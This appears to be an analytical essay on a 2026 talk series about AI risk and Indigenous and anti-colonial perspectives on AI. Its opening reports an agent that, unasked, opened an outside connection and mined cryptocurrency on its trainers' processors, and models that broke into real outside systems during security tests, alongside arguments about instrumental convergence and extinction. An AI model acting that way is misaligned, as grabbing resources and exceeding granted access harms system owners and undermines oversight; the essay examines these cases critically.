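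SAND's reading list for the talk includes an "Alibaba Security Paper", evidently *Let It Flow* (2025). The paper describes how a team at the Chinese company trained an AI agent to write software. Early one morning, the company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or a break-in. When the alerts continued, they compared the times with their records and found that the agent had started the activity. It had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

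The case is good evidence that an agent can acquire resources and bypass security without being instructed to. It is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent takes resources because they help it reach its goal. The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" but does not show what goal the agent was pursuing. Mining took computing power away from training, and there is no sign that the agent had a use for the money. The agent may have been repeating something from its training data, or trying actions more or less at random, as agents do in this kind of training.

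Many researchers think the danger of extinction is overstated, and some of them object mainly to hype. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whom Voices of VR quotes, call "AI" a marketing term, but a system can still do harm if its name is misleading.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a better argument, which is that being clever does not give a machine power, because people have to give it access to money, weapons or infrastructure. People would first try it on less important work, where a machine that pursued its instructions in some mad way would fail. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence. He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but found no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that the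 argument from instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

Alibaba's agent is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because it got out of bounds during training, before anyone had decided to trust it. More such cases followed in 2026. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an October interview with Harris and the director of a new documentary about AI, mentions a number of AI-driven hacks since the film came out in March. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment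 in the four incidents.

Companies are evidently worse at keeping AI contained than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires. But people noticed these failures and could correct them. To cause extinction, an AI would have to work against people for much longer and defeat their attempts to stop it. The incidents make Harris's fear harder to dismiss, but we can't infer from them how likely extinction is.

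### The arms race and the plan for action

Harris says that people who believe AI is dangerous keep building it because they are in an arms race. Suppose two companies would both prefer that neither built a machine nobody can control. Each also thinks it would be worse off if only its rival built one, so both go ahead. The same reasoning applies to countries.

Harris told Democracy Now! that the AI race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" is greater than each side's fear of losing to the other. If an uncontrolled machine would destroy the winner too, neither side gains by being first, and each would stop if it trusted the other to stop. His model is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that is also on SAND's list. In a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, he and Raskin discuss how the film helped President Reagan grasp what nuclear war would mean, four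 years before the first agreement to cut nuclear arsenals. Raskin says the world needs a "Day After for AI".

An agreement on AI would be harder to reach. Everyone knew what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while experts still disagree about whether AI could kill everybody. A government that doubts the danger still has a reason to race to build it. Software is also much easier to hide from inspectors than missiles are, although the big data centres used to train it are not.

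In the last half hour or so, Harris set out a four-step plan and discussed local bans, lawsuits and citizens' assemblies. He also recruited for the Human Movement, which the Center for Humane Technology describes as a collective recognition that people can refuse the "disastrous default path on AI". He told Hagens he wants governments, among other things, to limit surveillance, help people who lose their livelihoods, and set red lines that every country observes so that nobody builds an AI beyond human control.

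There was also advice on talking to teenagers. In March, Harris had imagined, half joking, a rule that Silicon Valley could sell only products its own children used for eight hours a day. He thought this would solve about 90% of the problems with children and technology. The rule would be unworkable as a law, but it shows that he wants the people who make a product to bear the consequences of the harm it does.

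### Spiritual hopes and incentives

An hour and twelve minutes in, the conversation turned to a topic labeled "Spiritual Hopes vs Incentives" in SAND's notes. The founders once had great spiritual hopes, such as Zaya Benazzo's hope that an understanding of oneness could end violence. Applied to AI, the hope would be that wiser people would build better machines.

Harris doubts this because, as he explains elsewhere, many of the people building AI already mean well. When Hagens said that the senior people he had met at AI companies were wonderful and cared about the living world, Harris agreed. But a company that slows down out of conscience may lose its customers and its best researchers to one that doesn't. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes much of this point in *Address by Christopher Olah* (Olah, 2026), which the Vatican published in May. He said that every leading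 AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and mentioned commercial and geopolitical pressure as well as pride and ambition. This is strong support for Harris because Olah has a stake in one of these companies, although Olah said only that incentives influence people, while Harris tends to treat them as deciding what happens.

Harris also showed the documentary at the Vatican. In Center for Humane Technology's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he recalls that the audience went quiet and says the situation is hard to face even for someone with a close connection to God. Over the next few days, he saw people become more hopeful as they understood what was driving the problem.

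Harris's own plan still depends on people changing their minds. Laws and treaties can change what is profitable for companies, but voters and politicians have to want them first. He made a similar point on his centre's podcast, Your Undivided Attention, saying that if everyone building and using AI believes the outcome is inevitable, then it will be, "like you're casting a spell". A change of heart could therefore matter a good deal if it led to rules that also bound companies whose leaders had not changed their minds.

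## May to late 2026: Indigenous and anti-colonial views of AI

In May 2026, SAND's series on AI moved from the dangers of the technology, which Tristan Harris had discussed, to the history and beliefs behind it. Most of the speakers in the next four sessions saw AI as a continuation of colonialism, with companies taking data, land and water much as empires took land and labour. They disagreed about what to do. The speakers in July asked whether anyone needed AI at all, while Vanessa Andreotti, a guest in October, had been experimenting with chatbots since 2024.

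| Part | Date in 2026 | Speakers | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | May | Tiokasin Ghosthorse, Pooja Prema | Not named |
| 3 | 10 July (podcast 6 August) | Lyla June Johnston, Ashley Nicole Leitka, Kathy Wan Povi Sanchez | Not named |
| 4 | Podcast 10 September | Christian Ortiz, Thema Monroe-White | Christian Ortiz |
| 5 | Podcast 15 October | Bayo Akomolafe, Vanessa Andreotti | Alnoor Ladha |

SAND had not released a sixth session by 22 October. The writer Baratunde Thurston, whom it listed in August as an upcoming guest, had not appeared by then. Another announced speaker, the journalist Karen Hao, had not appeared either. Her book *Empire of AI* compares AI companies to colonial empires.

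### Ghosthorse and Prema on the Earth's intelligence

Tiokasin Ghosthorse, a member of the Cheyenne River Lakota Nation, founded First Voices Radio and hosted it until its last broadcast in 2025. According to Science and Nonduality's *The Great AI Unraveling, Part 2*, he described AI as the latest ship on the shore. He also calls the language of technology "present-phobic", meaning that it offers people an escape from the present into an imagined future. AI companies do ask people to accept costs now for the sake of cures and abundance later. But thinking about the future is not always an escape. Under the Haudenosaunee principle of considering the seventh generation, people look much further ahead than any AI company does. Ghosthorse's complaint makes more sense when people use the future as an excuse to neglect what they owe others today.

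In biology, "conspecific aggression" means fighting between members of one species. Ghosthorse uses the term for a species that competes so hard over shared resources that it turns on itself. The arms race Harris describes between AI companies could end the same way, although Harris attributes it to each company's fear of its rivals. Such competition is avoidable. The economist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had shared pastures and irrigation water for centuries under rules they made themselves.

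Pooja Prema, a writer and ritual artist from Kerala in South India, calls the Earth and cosmos "the real motherboard" and contrasts its curving, relational intelligence with AI's linear grid. Lyla June Johnston, who spoke in July, studied in her doctoral research how Indigenous nations shaped large regions of the Americas to produce food for people and other species. Managing land this way might be an example of relational intelligence in practice. It takes generations of watching particular places and living with the results of mistakes.

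Taken literally, "linear" is wrong, because a neural network has nonlinear steps between its layers. Without them, the whole network would reduce to a single linear calculation. A better version of Prema's point is that language models learn mainly from what people have written, and much of what people know about land was never written down. A company could connect a model to soil sensors, but that would only give the model more information about a place, not a stake in what happened there.

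Ghosthorse also said that there is no artificial intuition. Edward Frenkel had said much the same about mathematics, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 count against that claim. Ghosthorse may have meant something closer to the "felt sense" in the body that people were asked to notice in the session's opening exercise, and results in mathematics have no bearing on that.

### Refusal, land and bias

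SAND introduced the July session, "Superfluity of AI", by saying that many Indigenous nations had deliberately chosen not to pursue certain technologies. Similarly, the Amish today decide whether to adopt a device by asking what it will do to the community. These examples are a useful answer to people who call AI inevitable, but a community that refuses AI is still affected by other people's use of it. The speakers therefore also discussed companies that want to build data centres on Native land and surveillance by immigration authorities.

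Ashley Nicole Leitka, who comes from the Absentee Shawnee Tribe and the Oglala and Sicangu Lakota nations, works on sovereignty at Honor the Earth, an organisation that publishes a toolkit on data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. The worldwide share is a poor guide to how one large site affects the water and power supply of people nearby. Sovereignty gives a tribe some power to reject such a site. A tribal government could also approve one for the income, and anyone who defends its right to decide would have to accept that choice.

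The speakers also talked about why ceremonies are never filmed and about choosing to pass on knowledge orally. Both practices now have the added benefit of keeping the ceremonies and knowledge out of companies' AI training data.

The fourth session presented the strongest evidence. Thema Monroe-White, who teaches AI policy at George Mason University, discussed a study in which she and three colleagues gave language models open-ended prompts and examined how the models portrayed different groups. Science and Nonduality sums up the pattern as "John is the doctor and Juan is the patient". Open-ended prompts matter because a model may answer direct questions about race carefully and still give the less powerful roles to the same groups in the stories it writes.

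Monroe-White and Christian Ortiz, a self-described Afro-Indigenous decolonial social scientist, traced this bias to the origins of the field. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed statistical methods that machine learning still uses. That history is a better argument against Galton's belief that intelligence is one quantity on which everybody can be ranked than against his methods. AI companies encourage the same belief when they advertise a single score. The history doesn't make the methods racist, and Monroe-White's own framework uses computation to diagnose social harms. Ortiz offered his own AI system, Justice AI GPT, as a model of refusal.

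Some people inside the field make a similar criticism without appealing to Indigenous cosmology. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Bird (2025) argues that ecological, language and meaning crises are converging, and that large AI companies are making all three worse. He blames fellow language engineers for sticking to "a scalability story that is failing humanity", but wants them to redesign the technology, not abandon it.

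### The shared hallucination

Andreotti, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, also publishes as Vanessa Machado de Oliveira. She and Bayo Akomolafe, a Nigerian writer on SAND's board, already knew each other's views on AI. In *The Wild Chatbot*, Dougald Hine (2025) announced a public conversation with both of them for February 2025.

Andreotti's argument at SAND starts from her view that modern societies teach everyone to assume that things are separate. People who think they are separate from a forest can treat it as a stock of timber. If the assumption is false, modern people share a kind of hallucination, and an AI that learns from their writing will learn it too. AI would then spread an old error faster without introducing a new one.

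This is close to nonduality, but Andreotti draws a less comforting conclusion from it than SAND's founders once did. When the session's host, activist Alnoor Ladha, pressed both guests on AI's harms, Andreotti answered that people are entangled with the dirt, not just with the flowers and the moon.

In AI research, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A model trained to predict text can make such errors because it may assign a false sentence as high a probability as a true one.

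The bee story suits Andreotti's comparison well, since a person wrote it and the machine repeated it as fact. Models pick up assumptions in much the same way. A model trained mostly on texts that treat rivers as resources will tend to treat them that way too, in answers that sound neutral. But models also invent court cases and journal articles, which is a failure to reproduce the record rather than a faithful repetition of modern society's assumptions. The two problems need different remedies, because training a model entirely on relational philosophy would not stop it from inventing references, and eliminating its factual errors could still leave it describing rivers as resources.

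Anyone can check whether a court case exists, but it is much less clear how to check whether things are separate. People obviously aren't separate from the air they need to live, but they are separate in the sense that one can be hungry while another is full. Most of Andreotti's politics depends only on the first kind of connection, but to show that separation is a hallucination, she would have to explain away the difference between the hungry person and the full one.

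The United Nations University objects to the word "hallucination" even in its technical sense, because it shifts the blame for a fabrication from the developer to the machine. Andreotti's use could shift the blame to everybody. If all modern people share the hallucination, an executive who approves a data centre may seem no more responsible than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. *Clearing the Field* (2025), a discussion guide from the Meta-Relationality Institute, part of Andreotti's circle, partly addresses this problem. It lists six harms of AI, including the taking of Indigenous knowledge and the concentration of power in a few companies, and adds that many of them "did not originate in AI". It asks readers to reflect on the roots of each harm without blaming AI itself, and to say what would have to change in government and corporate practice.

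Akomolafe was more interested in how AI changes people's idea of themselves. In *The Souls of Black Folk*, W. E. B. Du Bois described a question he sensed behind white people's conversation with him: "How does it feel to be a problem?" Akomolafe suggested that the question now applies to humans in general. Workers face a version of it when an employer asks them to justify doing work that AI could do. Still, the burden falls unevenly, as it did in Du Bois's time. Ladha brought up Kenyan content moderators, some of whom read descriptions of abuse so that AI systems could learn to filter them out.

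Akomolafe also said he had coaxed the chatbot Claude into becoming a co-author with its own name, Polyphren. The University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, about a study by the philosopher Lucy Osler, explains that chatbots often build on the user's own interpretation of reality, so a false belief can grow during a conversation. A chatbot that accepts a new name may therefore only be following the user's lead.

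### Andreotti's chatbots

Andreotti began experimenting with AI towards the end of her book *Outgrowing Modernity*, according to an account quoted in Corrigan's *Giving some very precise attention to AI* (2025). In January 2025 her collective, Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures (GTDF), released a free book, *Burnout From Humans* (2025), together with a chatbot. The book credits two co-authors, Dorothy Ladybugboss, a pen name of Andreotti's, and Aiden Cinnamon Tea, the chatbot. Most of it is in Aiden's voice.

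Aiden was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT customised with written instructions and documents. DS106's *Experiment with Metarelational AI Prompting with Aiden Cinnamon Tea*, an exercise in using the bot, says Aiden is meant to resist quick fixes and draw users towards "complexity, discomfort, and relational accountability". According to GTDF's *AI storm signals* (2025), people downloaded the book 2,500 times and started over 500 conversations in the first ten days. GTDF had expected substantial public resistance, but it did not come. These figures show interest, but they don't measure whether anybody went on to treat land or other people differently.

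The project says that its bots work through "ontological inference", while most AI training refines predictions from past data. *MetaRelational AI*, a post on an open-education forum, reproduces the claim. The education writer Downes (2025) quoted the phrase in a note with the same title and added, "Whatever that means." His doubt is reasonable, because ChatGPT got its abilities from the kind of training that the project criticises. Instructions can change how the model answers, but they draw on ways of talking it has already learned.

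GTDF wants people to treat AI as a subject, meaning a presence that can shape them as much as they shape it. GTDF's *dangerous inquiry* distinguishes this from personifying AI or befriending it. The claim is modest if it means only that a chatbot influences its users, since a social media feed does that too. But a chatbot that has a first name and narrates a book about burnout encourages the personification GTDF says it avoids.

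In *Your Prompt Is Not My Emergency*, a passage in Aiden's voice, Andreotti (2025) gives a practical reason for the approach, arguing that people who treat AI as a vending machine for answers are rehearsing how they treat land, water and one another. Kant argued similarly that cruelty to animals makes people harder towards humans. The argument works even if AI feels nothing, but it needs evidence that the habit carries over, and people don't generally think that being rude to an actual vending machine affects how they treat others.

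GTDF goes further and compares people who accept AI only as a servant to those who welcome immigrants only for jobs nobody else wants. Immigrants suffer from such treatment, but the comparison assumes that chatbots can suffer too, which is still an open question. GTDF also responds to the charge that AI damages human relationships, which Prema and Ghosthorse had raised when discussing young people who turn to AI instead of elders. It says most AI reproduces the transactional relationships modern people already have. That may be true, but a young person could still be worse off turning to a chatbot than to an elder.

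The most obvious objection is that the project supports the industry it criticises. Andreotti's best-known book is *Hospicing Modernity*, and a participant in the forum discussion *Witnessing with AI* asked which aspect of modernity is being hospiced if AI is a co-author.

GTDF's *Ecological Costs of AI* concedes that AI depends on exploited labour and causes ecological damage. But it argues that avoiding AI entirely would mean giving up smartphones, navigation apps and health scans, and that most of AI's strongest opponents use it when they recruit others through social media. It adds that abstaining cannot undo the damage computing has already done. GTDF says most computing power now feeds distraction, and proposes redirecting some of it to help people face what is happening to the planet.

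This argument works against people who demand purity, but someone can object to chatbots without demanding it. They can refuse chatbots and keep a phone, just as they can give up flying and still take the bus. A conversation with Aiden also redirects computing only if it replaces time spent scrolling. Otherwise, it adds to the total. A few thousand conversations would have made little difference to OpenAI's income or electricity use, so the objection applies mainly to the example the project sets.

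GTDF acknowledges that some Indigenous people see its work as a betrayal, and says such refusals come from care and memory. Others take part, and one prototype, a "climate fraud detective", is a partnership with an institute of the Huni Kui people in the Amazon. GTDF asks dissenters to consent to the inquiry even if they won't join it, and says it will not let them "dominate the terms of engagement". That is a lot to ask of people who expect a data centre on their land, although GTDF's chatbots did not bring the developers there.

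By October 2026 Andreotti's group had retired Aiden and a second chatbot, Braider Tumbleweed. The University of Victoria's *A Meta-Relational Approach to AI* describes a six-week course that draws on the book and a later report.

### Starhawk and ancestral intelligence

On 13 September 2026, SAND held a Community Gathering outside the series with Starhawk, a Pagan writer and activist who teaches permaculture, a way of growing food that imitates natural ecosystems. Rae Abileah, a Jewish faith leader who works with SAND, facilitated it. SAND's announcement, *Rooted Action*, proposed considering how to keep "ancestral and ecological intelligence alive" as artificial intelligence rises. The July session had already used "AI" to mean "ancestral intelligence", in connection with a model of healing by Kathy Wan Povi Sanchez, an elder of the Tewa Pueblo of San Ildefonso in New Mexico.

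AI took up only a few minutes of the hour. The conversation went from the fight over data centres to ancestral intelligence, and then to reading the Bible in its Mesopotamian context. SAND had planned the gathering partly for people of European descent, who often asked after watching its films how to reconnect with land and ancestry. Many of them have to recover traditions that their families stopped passing on long ago. A language model might help by finding and explaining old texts, but people would still have to learn the practices and teach them to others. Starhawk does this work through Earth Activist Training, which teaches permaculture together with political organising.
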